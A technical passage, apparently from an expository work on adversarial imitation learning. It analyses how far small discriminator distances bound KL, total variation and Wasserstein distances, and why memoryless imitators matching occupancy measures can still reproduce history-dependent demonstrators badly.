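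The required network size grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend on the document's length. But the theorem multiplies the distinguisher's running time by (k · 2ᵏ) raised to a power of order k/ε². If the unknown constant in the exponent is 1, this factor is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ for k = 10 and ε = 0.1. Cao and Vempala think exponential time is unavoidable for some distributions. If the documents list large numbers with their prime factors, a small distinguisher can check the factors by multiplying them, but the model has to factor each number.

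Three other conditions matter for imitation.

- The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the true distribution. Gradient descent on a finite sample may not.
- Every test starts from a real document. An imitator that has run for much longer than k steps may be in a situation that its demonstrator would never have reached, as with behavioural cloning.
- The advantage is an average over positions. A model that fails completely at one position in 1,000 can still have an advantage of only 0.001.

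Proving that a generator fools networks is hard when the generator must be fast and has only a short seed. The result does not conflict with that difficulty, because a language model can draw fresh random numbers for every token, and Cao and Vempala let it run far longer than the distinguishers.

### What indistinguishability would guarantee

Suppose no test in a large class T separates complete records of the imitator's episodes from the demonstrator's by more than ε. Then any harm that a test in T can recognise from the record is at most ε more likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator.

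The guarantee also covers later processing of the record, provided that the processing and a test of its output together fit within T. If a program that meets this condition predicts the wear on a machine from the record of a shift, then predicted excessive wear is also at most ε more likely. For tests on K independent episodes, the margin is at most Kε if the test fits within T once all but one of the episodes are fixed. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest that closeness in Wasserstein distance may be too strong a goal. Output that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from real data should be good enough for people and for any later use that runs in polynomial time.

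This standard also ranks two earlier imitators better than total variation does. The fault-light imitator fails for any ε below 0.005, because the test "light on and machine running" detects its whole difference from the demonstrator. The imitator that takes its coin flips from a 64-bit seed has a total variation distance of almost 1 from the demonstrator, but if its pseudorandom generator is good, no test that ignores the seed can exploit the difference.

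Suppose a plant manager chooses the times of safety inspections at random, and an imitator chooses them with a pseudorandom generator. No efficient test of the timetable alone can tell the two apart, but a contractor who has the generator's seed can predict every inspection the imitator schedules. Indistinguishability therefore applies only to observers whose information and computing power fall within T. It does not protect against a harm that no test in T can recognise from the record.

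The value of ε matters as much as the class of tests. With an ε of 0.01, the imitator could cause a harm in one episode in 100 that the demonstrator never causes. A negligible ε would rule this out for long enough seeds, but "negligible" describes how ε behaves as m grows and gives no figure for any particular system. Experiments also cannot establish that every test in T fails. Training ten discriminators shows only that those ten runs did not find a difference. In the experiment with 50 seed bits, all four discriminators missed a difference that a laptop can find in a second.

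## When the distance does control KL, total variation or Wasserstein distance

A small neural-net distance can imply a small KL divergence, total variation or Wasserstein distance if the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions are more regular than the output of a pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers design to have no structure that a feasible test can detect. The theorems that prove this differ mainly in what they assume about the two distributions, so their value for imitation depends on whether a real demonstrator meets the assumption.

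### Rich classes, with no assumption about the behaviour

A distance of exactly zero implies that the two distributions are equal if weighted sums of discriminators can approximate every bounded continuous function. Zhang and colleagues show that weighted sums of single rectified neurons can do this even if the neurons' weight vectors have length at most 1. Multiplying such a neuron's weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so larger coefficients in the sum make up for smaller weights.

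Under the same condition, if the distances for a sequence of imitators shrink towards zero, the imitators' distributions converge weakly to the demonstrator's. This means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the demonstrator. Like the earlier bound for continuous costs, this result does not cover sharp events such as a car touching the kerb.

Convergence can also be very slow. Zhang and colleagues measure it by the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which runs from 0 to 2 and is the integral probability metric over all functions with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. For single rectified neurons and records scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, their bound on this distance shrinks like d_F to the power 2/(n + 3) for n inputs, the rate given earlier. With 12 inputs the exponent is 2/15, so ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a neural-net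 distance of 0.001 limits the bounded-Lipschitz distance only to about 0.4. Lowering that limit to 0.1 takes a neural-net distance of about 0.00000003. Even 0.001 is hard to certify, because their sampling theorem for the same neurons allows an error of up to 12.6/√m from m independent records at 95% confidence, and reducing this error to 0.001 takes about 160 million records.

In an invented example, total variation stays fixed while the difference measured by a simple discriminator shrinks. A demonstrator sets a valve anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The imitator favours settings near multiples of 1/k, with probability density 1 + cos(2πkx). The cosine ripple has the same height for every k, so total variation is always 1/π. A threshold rule such as "the setting is below t" integrates the ripple from 0 to t, where most of it cancels, so the measured difference is at most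 1/(2πk). A rectified neuron with slope 1 in effect integrates the ripple twice, so the difference is at most 1/(2π²k²).

| k | Total variation | Best threshold rule | Wasserstein distance | Best rectified neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.101 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.318 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.00051 |
| 100 | 0.318 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 | 0.0000051 |

The Wasserstein distance, which here equals the bounded-Lipschitz distance, is 2k times the distance given by the best neuron, and k can be arbitrarily large. It is also proportional to the square root of the best neuron's distance. For one input (n = 1), the exponent 2/(n + 3) is 1/2, so no theorem could improve the exponent in that case.

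### When the log density ratio lies in the span

KL divergence needs a stronger condition, but the proof is short. By definition, KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, which is minus the average of log(p/q) under q. Adding the two directions therefore gives

KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) = E_p[log(p/q)] − E_q[log(p/q)].

The right-hand side is the difference in the average of a single function, the log density ratio. If that function lies in the span of F, the span inequality gives

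KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ‖log(p/q)‖_F · d_F(p, q).

A bound on total variation follows from Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). The smaller of the two KL divergences is at most half their sum, so TV is at most half the square root of the right-hand side.

The fault-light example illustrates the bound if both operators are slightly unreliable. Suppose the demonstrator pauses the machine for 99% of lit fault lights and the imitator for 90%. The log ratio is 0.095 for a pause, −2.303 for carrying on, and 0 when the light is off. If F contains all functions with scores from 0 to 1, the norm of the log ratio is its range, 2.398. The distance is the probability that the light is on, 0.00005, times the difference in pause rates, 0.09, which gives 0.0000045. Multiplying the norm by the distance gives a bound of 0.0000108 on the sum of the two KL divergences, which is also their exact sum.

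The norm grows slowly as the demonstrator becomes more reliable. If the demonstrator carried on under only one lit light in a million, the norm would be about 11.6. If it always paused, the norm would be infinite and the bound would exclude nothing. The norm is also infinite whenever something has positive probability under one distribution and zero probability under the other. A finite set of recordings of continuous behaviour always has this problem, because it puts all its probability on a finite number of points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the size of the norm explains why, in some experiments with image generators, the likelihood of held-out images got worse as the adversarial loss improved. Image distributions tend to be sharply peaked or to have no density at all, which makes the norm huge or infinite.

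Imitation has one advantage here over image generation. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so its factors cancel in the ratio. Write P and Q for the demonstrator's and the imitator's distributions over trajectories of T steps, and π_D and π_I for their policies. If both policies are memoryless, the log ratio of P and Q is a sum over steps of

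g(s, a) = log π_D(a | s) − log π_I(a | s).

The average of that sum is T times the average of g over the undiscounted occupancy measure, and therefore

KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ T · ‖g‖_F · d_F(p, q).

A discriminator that sees single steps can thus control a divergence between whole trajectories, provided g lies in its span. The designer knows one part of g, log π_I, because it comes from the imitator's network, and the discriminator can take it as an input. The other part, log π_D, is unknown when the demonstrator is human. In the example with 99% and 90%, the bound over a shift of 100 steps is 0.00108, which limits total variation over whole shifts to 0.016. The true value is 0.00045.

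### Discriminators matched to a family of distributions

A designer can ensure that the log ratio lies in the span by choosing discriminators to suit the imitator. Bai and colleagues call the general property restricted approximability. A class F has this property for a family of distributions if, for any two members of the family, a small d_F implies a small Wasserstein distance. That implication may fail badly outside the family. Their theorems assume that the demonstrator's distribution, like the imitator's, belongs to the family.

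| Family | Matching discriminators | What a distance d_F guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians in n dimensions, with standard deviations from σ_min to σ_max | Single rectified neurons with slope at most 1 | W ≤ C · √n · (σ_max/σ_min) · d_F |
| Mixtures of Gaussians with variance 1 and centres within D of the origin | Differences between two log densities | W² ≤ (D² + 1) · d_F |
| Exponential families | Weighted sums of the family's features | KL ≤ (v_max/v_min²) · d_F² |
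| Invertible networks | Networks up to two layers deeper than the generator | W² ≤ C · d_F |
| Injective networks | Larger networks that read blurred records | W² ≤ C · (blurred d_F + η · log(1/η)) |

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, C stands for a different constant in each row, v_min and v_max are variances, and η is the width of the blur.

**Gaussians.** A Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance matrix, and single neurons can detect a change in either. A linear function is the difference of two rectified neurons that face opposite ways, so one of the two detects at least half of any shift in the mean. A neuron that starts to respond at the mean has an average output of about 0.4 standard deviations, so its average output changes with the spread. The proof gives a bound on the Wasserstein distance with a constant of about 5 and a factor of √n. With 12 inputs and σ_max twice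 σ_min, a distance of 0.001 limits the Wasserstein distance to 0.035, compared with roughly 0.4 for arbitrary distributions. The factor of √n is unavoidable, because a difference in spread can add up over all n directions while each neuron responds to only one.

Suppose a mixture of Gaussians has many separate modes, with centres within 3 units of the origin. A discriminator distance of 0.001 then limits the Wasserstein distance to √(10 · 0.001) = 0.1. This bound rules out losing a large share of the modes but not losing a rare one, because dropping a component with 1% of the probability that lies 3 units from the rest gives a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.03.

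**Exponential families** are distributions whose density is proportional to exp(θ · T(x)), where T(x) is a list of features and θ a list of weights. The matching discriminators are weighted sums of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the same class that Abbeel and Ng used for apprenticeship learning. Within the family, matching the average of every feature fixes the whole distribution, not just the expected reward. v_min and v_max are the smallest and largest variance, anywhere in the family, of a weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1. A rare feature makes v_min tiny, about 0.00005 for the fault light. If some other feature has a variance of 0.25, the bound is 100 million times the squared distance, so it guarantees a KL below 0.01 only when the distance is below 0.00001.

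The operator who pauses exactly when the light is on shows why the demonstrator has to belong to the exponential family. With the features "light on" and "machine paused", that family contains only distributions in which the light and the pause are independent. It includes the imitator that pauses at random but not the operator, so a distance of 0 between them does not imply that their distributions are close.

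**Invertible networks.** The generator maps n Gaussian random numbers to n outputs through invertible layers. The log density of an output can be computed by inverting the layers to recover the random numbers, taking their Gaussian log density, and correcting for how much each layer stretches space. The weight matrices stretch space equally everywhere, so they contribute only a constant, and the activation functions need one extra branch per layer. A network can therefore compute log p − log q for any two members of the family. This log ratio is itself a discriminator with norm at most 1, so the sum of the two KL divergences is at most d_F. The bound on Wasserstein distance follows because a generator with limited slope does not spread its outputs too widely.

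Bai and colleagues also limit how strongly each layer may stretch or compress its input, since some restriction is needed to keep pseudorandom generators out of the family. The sampling error shrinks like (n²/δ²) · √(log m/m) for m samples, where δ is the smallest standard deviation among the random inputs. The number of samples needed therefore grows polynomially with n, but it can still be impractically large. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 with n = 12 and δ = 0.1 takes about 7 · 10¹³ samples.

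**Injective networks** have fewer random inputs than outputs, so their outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, like a sheet of paper in a room. Distributions on two such surfaces usually have infinite KL divergence, even if the surfaces nearly touch. Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise of width η to both distributions, which gives them densities, and use discriminators that approximate the log densities of the blurred distributions. If the resulting distance between the blurred distributions is 0.001 at η = 0.001, the Wasserstein distance between the original distributions is at most about 0.09, again ignoring constants. This requires a much more powerful discriminator, whose slope may have to grow like 1/η⁴.

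Bai and colleagues also tested the invertible case in 10 dimensions. They generated data from a random two-layer invertible network and trained a second network of the same shape to imitate it. They used matching discriminators and ran each method from six random starting points. The KL divergence began between 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. The distance estimated by a freshly trained discriminator rose and fell with the KL divergence and tracked progress much better than the training loss did.

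A further experiment removed the effect of training by comparing networks with slightly perturbed copies of themselves. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the measured distance and the sum of the KL divergences was 0.73 for matching discriminators and 0.75 for ordinary ones, so the special architecture may matter less than the theory suggests. The worst outliers came from perturbations that left the weight matrices badly conditioned, which put the networks outside the family that the theorem covers. These results are encouraging for small problems with a known family, although a KL divergence of 1 still allows a total variation distance of 0.7.

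### Smooth densities and half-spaces

Gerber, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Density estimation using the perceptron*, replace the named family with an assumption of smoothness. Their discriminators are very weak. Each computes a weighted sum of the record's entries and answers yes if the sum exceeds a threshold, so it divides the space of records into two half-spaces. Let d_H be the largest difference in probability that p and q give to any half-space. If both distributions have densities on a ball of radius 1 with β derivatives of limited overall size, then

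TV(p, q) ≤ C · d_H(p, q)^(2β/(2β + n + 1)),

where C depends on n, β and the limit on the derivatives.

The valve example shows where the exponent comes from when n = 1. Give the ripple a height A, so that the imitator's density is 1 + A · cos(2πkx). Its β-th derivative has size A · (2πk)^β, so a limit on that derivative restricts A to order 1/k^β. With A of that order, total variation is A/π and shrinks like 1/k^β, while the best threshold rule measures A/(2πk), which shrinks like 1/k^(β+1). Total variation therefore scales as the threshold distance raised to the power β/(β + 1), as the theorem says. Gerber and colleagues prove that the theorem's exponent is optimal in every dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

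With 12 inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is 4/17, and a half-space distance d_H of 0.001 limits total variation to about 0.2, ignoring the constant. With ten derivatives, the limit is 0.015. For Gaussian mixtures, which have infinitely many derivatives, total variation is proportional to d_H apart from a logarithm raised to the power (n + 1)/2. This logarithmic factor is large in 12 dimensions, so a distance of 0.001 still allows a total variation of about 0.17.

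Weak discriminators need surprisingly little extra data to learn a smooth density. One method is to choose the smooth density with the smallest half-space distance from the recordings. With 12 inputs and two derivatives, halving its total variation error takes about 360 times as much data, compared with 256 times for the best possible method. Gerber and colleagues take this as a reason why simple discriminators can work in practice. They credit this success to the regularity of the data, whereas others credit large networks.

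d_H is hard to compute. Moving a boundary slightly either changes nothing or puts a data point on the other side, so there is no gradient to follow. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the best half-space for two samples in time polynomial in the number of inputs. A trained neuron, like any trained discriminator, therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance.

Energy distance avoids the search by averaging over half-spaces. Let X and X′ be independent draws from p, and Y and Y′ independent draws from q. Then

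energy distance² = 2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

If p and q are equal, the three terms cancel. Gerber and colleagues show that energy distance equals the squared difference in probability, added up over all half-spaces, times a factor that depends only on n. One can calculate it from the distances between pairs of records in two samples, without training a discriminator, and it has usable gradients. It is also a maximum mean discrepancy, with the kernel ‖x‖ + ‖y‖ − ‖x − y‖. Energy distance bounds total variation with the same exponent as before. Raising every distance in the formula to a power u between 0 and 2 changes the exponent to 2β/(2β + n + u), so a small u brings the learning rate close to the best possible.

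Energy distance also gives a rule for when to stop training. Gerber and colleagues simultaneously bound the total variation distance between the demonstrator and each imitator in a series, provided each imitator supplies enough fresh samples. The bound needs only samples, not access to the imitator's probabilities. But it contains an unknown constant, and the demonstrator and every imitator must be smooth.

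Half-spaces do much worse at deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. For hard pairs of smooth densities with 12 inputs and two derivatives, a test based on the best half-space needs about 300 million times as many samples to detect a difference ten times smaller, while the best known test needs 100,000 times as many. Both figures leave out logarithmic factors.

### Deterministic actions

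Imitation often violates these assumptions, most plainly when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose a machine sorts parts by length into two bins. Lengths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the demonstrator divides them into 100 bands of width 0.01 and assigns successive bands to alternate bins. The imitator puts every part in the opposite bin.

Total variation is 1 because the demonstrator and the imitator never choose the same bin for a given part. But with the bins encoded as −1 and +1, the largest difference measurable with a half-space is only 0.01, because a half-space can isolate only one band and the differences in the others cancel. The Wasserstein distance is also at most 0.01, since changing each part's recorded length by one band turns the imitator's records into the demonstrator's. The smoothness theorem does not apply because each length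 goes with only one action, so lengths and actions have no joint density.

A designer can randomise the imitator's actions so that every action has some probability. This makes KL(p ‖ q) finite if the two policies visit the same states, but KL(q ‖ p) stays infinite as long as the demonstrator is deterministic. Adding the same noise to both sets of records, as in the injective case, restores the densities, but the guarantee then covers only the differences that remain detectable after the noise is added. Noise of width 0.001 in the lengths would leave the bands visible, while noise of width 0.05 would erase them. Adding noise to the demonstrator's actual commands would also work in principle, but it changes the behaviour to be copied and could be dangerous in tasks such as surgery.

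### Contact and hard limits

A distribution has no density if it puts positive probability on exact values. Physical contact causes this, since a standing robot's foot is at height zero for much of the time. Command limits can cause it too, as with the finished KlaskTron-IL player, which nearly always commanded its maximum velocity. The designer can choose a policy output that does not concentrate at the limit, but the physics imposes ground contact on both the demonstrator and the imitator.

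A density that stops abruptly at a limit is a problem even without a spike. The jump counts as less than half a derivative under the half-space theorem's measure of smoothness. With 12 inputs, the exponent is then below 1/14, so a half-space distance of 0.001 allows a total variation of more than 0.6.

### Discrete choices

For a finite list of K possible outcomes, Gerber and colleagues have a theorem that needs no smoothness. One assigns each outcome a point in a space of about log K dimensions and keeps the points well apart, which an error-correcting code can do. Then

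TV ≤ C · √K · (log K)^(1/4) · energy distance.

Ignoring the constant, the factor is about 170 for 10,000 state-action pairs, so an energy distance of 0.001 limits total variation to about 0.17. The approach does not extend to whole trajectories, because √K alone is about 10¹⁵ for the shift with 100 yes-or-no events.

A designer can satisfy this assumption by choosing the encoding. In the sorting example, the designer could record only the band and the bin, which gives 200 outcomes, and use such a code to place them. Neighbouring bands would no longer be close together, and the reversed decisions would produce an energy distance of at least about 0.05, ignoring the constant. The designer would have to know the bands beforehand, or at least record lengths finely enough to separate them.

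### An unknown demonstrator

The designer chooses the imitator's architecture and can match the discriminators to it. But the discriminator's input records contain states as well as actions, and the states depend partly on the environment. An invertible policy network therefore does not make the distribution of records a member of Bai and colleagues' invertible family. A human demonstrator's distribution may not belong to it either. If the log ratio lies outside the discriminator class but some discriminator approximates it to within ε everywhere, the bound on the two KL divergences becomes d_F + 2ε, but nobody knows ε when the demonstrator is human.

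Recordings cannot confirm an assumption such as smoothness, although they can refute it. For example, a demonstrator whose recordings are drawn at random from a fixed list of 10¹² points has no density, even if the points on the list were themselves drawn from a smooth density. By the birthday calculation, 100,000 recordings contain a repeat with a probability of only about 0.5%, and without a repeat they look exactly like draws from the smooth density.

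Only knowledge of how the demonstrator produces its behaviour can support such an assumption. If the demonstrator is a program with a known random policy, as in many robot benchmarks, the designer can compute log π_D and check at least the policy's part of the KL condition. If the demonstrator is a human driver, one might argue that small hand tremors spread the steering angle smoothly, but this argument does not apply to a decision such as whether to brake for a pedestrian.

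## Discriminators that judge single steps and demonstrators with memory

The previous section's bound on whole trajectories assumed a memoryless demonstrator. A demonstrator with memory chooses actions based partly on what happened earlier in the episode. GAIL's discriminator, like the one in the KlaskTron-IL run, takes one state-action pair at a time as input, so its input excludes earlier steps.

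### The two-alarm example

In another invented example, two alarms sound in every 100-step shift, and the state shows only whether an alarm is on. The demonstrator ignores the first alarm and checks a valve at the second. The imitator has no memory and checks the valve with probability 1/2 at each alarm. Checking the valve does not affect when the alarms sound.

Both operators average one check and one ignored alarm per shift, so their undiscounted occupancy measures are identical, with a frequency of 0.01 for "alarm on, check", 0.01 for "alarm on, ignore" and 0.98 for steps without an alarm. Every distance between the two measures is 0 for any discriminator class, even though the operators' whole shifts look very different.

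| First alarm, second alarm | Demonstrator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore, check | 1 | 1/4 |
| Check, ignore | 0 | 1/4 |
| Check, check | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ignore, ignore | 0 | 1/4 |

The total variation distance between the distributions over trajectories is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The imitator makes no checks in one shift out of four, which the demonstrator never does.

If this imitator checks with probability q at each alarm, it reproduces the demonstrator's shift with probability (1 − q) · q, which is at most 1/4 however well the imitator is trained.

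### A memoryless policy for every occupancy measure

The problem is general, because a classical theorem shows that for every policy, however it uses the history, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure.

Let ρ(s, a) be the discounted occupancy measure of a policy with memory, and let ρ(s) be its total for state s. Define a memoryless policy by

π′(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / ρ(s),

with any choice of action in states that the original policy never visits. The proof that π′ has occupancy measure ρ takes four steps.

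1. The environment's next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Under any policy, therefore, P(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · P(s′ | s, a).
2. Multiply this equation by (1 − γ) · γᵗ⁺¹ and add it up over all t. If μ is the distribution of the first state, the result is ρ(s′) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σ ρ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a).
3. By the definition of π′, one can write ρ(s) · π′(a | s) in place of ρ(s, a). The equation now involves only state totals and π′. The state totals ρ′ of the policy π′ satisfy the same equation, because steps 1 and 2 hold for π′ too.
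4. Subtract one equation from the other, and let D be the sum of |ρ(s) − ρ′(s)| over all states. Transition probabilities add up to 1, so D ≤ γ · D. Since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

The state totals agree, and π′ divides each total among the actions in the original proportions, so the two occupancy measures are equal.

Without discounting, the definition gives a checking probability of 0.01/0.02 = 1/2 in the two-alarm example. Discounting gives the first alarm more weight, so with γ = 0.99 and alarms always 30 steps apart, the checking probability falls to 0.425, and about 33% of shifts pass with no check.

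For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the construction changes slightly to use a separate rule for each time step. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, follow Puterman's textbook and have the new policy take action a in state s at step t with probability equal to the original policy's probability of s and a at step t, divided by its probability of s at step t. If the two policies have the same state probabilities at step t, this rule gives them the same state-action probabilities, and therefore the same state probabilities at step t + 1. The new policy depends only on the current state and the time step.

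A clock makes memory unnecessary if the alarms sound at fixed times, but it helps much less if their times vary. Suppose each alarm is equally likely to sound at any moment of the shift, independently of the other. The matching policy then checks with a probability equal to the fraction of the shift that has passed. The clock reduces how often the policy ignores the second alarm from 1 time in 2 to 1 time in 3, but one shift in four still passes with no check.

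Textbooks have long covered the theorem for finite and countable sets of states and actions. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, extended it to continuous sets and found exceptions when the expected number of visits is infinite, which cannot happen with discounting. They present the continuous case as new, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits discounted versions for very general spaces to Piunovskiy (1997) and several later papers.

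The theorem requires the state to contain everything the environment's next step depends on. The two-alarm example breaks this condition, because the chance of another alarm depends on how many have already sounded. The occupancy measures agree anyway because the operator's choices do not affect the alarms.

### What the theorem means for a single-step discriminator

The demonstrator and the memoryless policy π′ have the same occupancy measure, so every function of a single state-action pair has the same average under both. A discriminator that takes only single pairs as input therefore cannot distinguish them, regardless of its size or training time, and the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. With discounting, each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one memoryless policy, so perfect training would lead a memoryless imitator to π′.

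Some variants of GAIL also give the discriminator the next state. This adds nothing here, because for both policies the environment draws the next state in the same way from the current state and action. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) therefore treats the occupancy measure as the distribution of the transitions a policy collects.

Giving memory to the imitator but not the discriminator does not solve the problem either. Any imitator that averages one check per shift is at distance 0, and the discriminator's scores do not reward it for matching the demonstrator's order of actions. The imitator's share of shifts with no check could be anywhere from 0 to 1/2.

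### Costs that add up and costs that do not

Matching the occupancy measure is enough for any cost that adds up over steps, the kind the value-gap theorem covers. In the alarm example, the two operators ignore the same number of alarms on average and wear out the valve at the same rate.

Judging single steps is also enough when a harm is complete within one step and the state shows it. If the demonstrator never runs a machine with its guard open, that state-action pair has frequency 0, and an imitator with the same occupancy measure never does so either.

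The guarantee fails for harms made up of several steps that are each acceptable alone, such as a shift with no check. Or suppose a patient asks for a strong painkiller twice every night, and the nurse gives it only the first time. A memoryless imitator that matches the nurse's average grants each request half the time, so it gives a double dose on one night in four. The average number of doses is right, but the harm depends on how many are given in a single night.

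Mutti and colleagues study one such objective, how evenly an agent explores within a single episode. In their example, the agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to visit both. A memoryless agent has to choose at random each time it is in the middle, so it may visit one room twice and miss the other, even though its exploration is perfectly even when averaged over many episodes. An agent with memory visits both rooms every time. They proved that some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal for this objective, while memoryless policies are generally suboptimal. They also proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.

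### Evidence that human demonstrators depend on history

Whether a demonstrator counts as having memory depends on what the recorded state contains. *Chronos* (2026), a paper on long robot tasks, describes the difficulty that arises when two histories end in the same observation but call for different actions. Recordings of a human demonstrator leave out whatever the person remembers or intends.

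*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares behavioural cloning with and without a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. Some demonstrations came from people remotely controlling a simulated robot arm, and others from a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives success rates for networks that received objects' exact positions.

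| Task and demonstrator | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| Move a can, machine | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Move a can, one person | 95.3% | 100% |
| Move a can, six people | 86.0% | 100% |
| Fit a square nut, one person | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Fit a square nut, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, one person | 17.3% | 71.3% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms, six people | 11.3% | 65.3% |
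| Assemble a frame and hang a tool, one person | 29.3% | 19.3% |

Memory helped most on long tasks with human demonstrations, but there is little evidence for comparing human and machine demonstrations, because the algorithm that produced the machine demonstrations could not solve the harder tasks. Only the cube and can tasks have demonstrations from the machine, one person and six people. On the cube task, networks trained on human demonstrations succeeded every time even without memory. On the can task, memory raised success by 4.0 points with machine demonstrations, 4.7 with one person's and 14.0 with six people's. Memory lowered success on the tool-hanging task, except when the input was camera images, where it raised success from 20.0% to 67.3%.

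The larger gain with six people may come partly from pooling their recordings. Suppose three operators check the valve at every alarm and three never do. None of them uses memory, but in the pooled recordings the response to the first alarm predicts the response to the second. A mixture of memoryless demonstrators therefore behaves like a single demonstrator with memory. The machine demonstrations were also a mixture, since they came from several stages of the algorithm's training.

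More direct evidence comes from *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, August 2026), which trained networks on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks and tested how well they predicted held-out actions from observations of different ages. Observations about 10 steps old gave the best predictions, and all those less than 18 steps old gave better predictions than the current one. If people chose each action from the current observation alone, an older observation could not carry more information about the action. However, the test measures how much information trained networks can extract from an observation, which is not quite the same as how much it contains. Reaction time may explain part of the delay, but a delayed reaction also makes the action depend on the past.

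Lazzati and colleagues examined a case in which demonstrators opening a drawer paused for several steps at the handle before pulling, perhaps to make sure of the grip. The memoryless network's prediction error rose sharply at that point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demonstrator holds still for nine steps and pulls on the tenth. A memoryless imitator that also takes ten steps on average pulls with probability 1/10 at every step. It pulls within the first three steps 27% of the time and has still not pulled after 20 steps 12% of the time.

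Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, varied the demonstrator's memory. Their robot had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top, and the imitating network read only the two latest camera frames. When a memoryless script gave the demonstrations, the network did best when it chose a new action at every step. With human demonstrations, it did better when it carried out several predicted actions before reading new frames, because this committed it to one course of action. When they added hidden pauses and a hidden number of alignment movements to the script, carrying out several actions at a time again worked better.

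The robot's failures fit this explanation. It hovered over the table leg or repeated the alignment movement until time ran out, since two frames do not show how many times it has already aligned. The network trained on the script with memory still failed in these ways after three rounds of corrections, in which the demonstrator took over after a mistake. Zeng and colleagues call human experts "inevitably non-Markovian", but the experiment supports the weaker claim that imitators with short memories fail on human demonstrations in the same way as on demonstrations with known memory.

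These studies all used cloning, but their evidence about people also applies to adversarial imitation. Success rates alone are a poor measure of a demonstrator's memory. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much older observations improved prediction and how much success improved when the network committed to ten actions at a time. Predicting from older observations also limits the build-up of errors, which can improve success even when the demonstrator is memoryless.

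### History in the state

If the state contains the whole history, every policy is memoryless by definition. A discriminator that takes the history and the current action as input can represent any difference between trajectory distributions. For an episode of T steps, the total variation distance between two trajectory distributions is at most T times that between their occupancy measures over these enlarged states.

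A complete history is often unnecessary. In the alarm example, adding one bit, "an alarm has already sounded", makes the demonstrator memoryless. The coin-flipping imitator's occupancy distance then rises from 0 to 0.01, which a discriminator can detect. But the imitator also needs the bit, because without it the distance between its trajectories and the demonstrator's cannot fall below 3/4, and the discriminator only detects a difference that training cannot remove. To choose the bit, the designer also has to know what the demonstrator remembers.

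A window of recent steps requires less knowledge, but it can miss links between events too far apart to fit in it. Suppose the first alarm sounds between steps 31 and 40 and the second exactly 30 steps later. A discriminator that takes 30 consecutive steps as input never sees both alarms, so its distance for the coin-flipping imitator is still 0. With 31 steps, the distance is 0.025. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives a physical example. A robot that senses an off-centre weight while lifting an object should use that information at the next grasp, but the observation may have left the window by then.

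Longer windows need more demonstrations because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. One yes-or-no observation per step gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories over a 100-step shift. Lazzati and colleagues, using 50 demonstrations per task, report that policies that read the full history usually perform very poorly. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with 200 demonstrations from the script with memory, networks that read many frames also did badly when they chose new actions every few steps. With 1,000 demonstrations, networks with windows of 12 to 20 frames achieved 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame network.

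### Imitators that repeat their last action

A cloned imitator that receives a history may learn to repeat its previous action. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 50 steps and then driving for 50. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts every action correctly except the one that starts the car, so an imitator that follows it never pulls away.

According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), this failure occurs only when the demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and earlier actions are easy to recover from the history. Two camera frames may be enough, since the difference between them reveals the last movement. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that many researchers found cloning from a history did worse than cloning from a single frame.

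Adversarial imitation partly protects against this failure because the discriminator scores the imitator's own rollouts. A car that never pulls away spends far more steps stopped at a green light than the demonstrator does, and even a single-step discriminator can detect that difference. The cloning loss doesn't include those extra steps because it is computed only on the recorded trajectories. If adversarial training starts from a cloned policy, the resulting policy can still fail to pull away.

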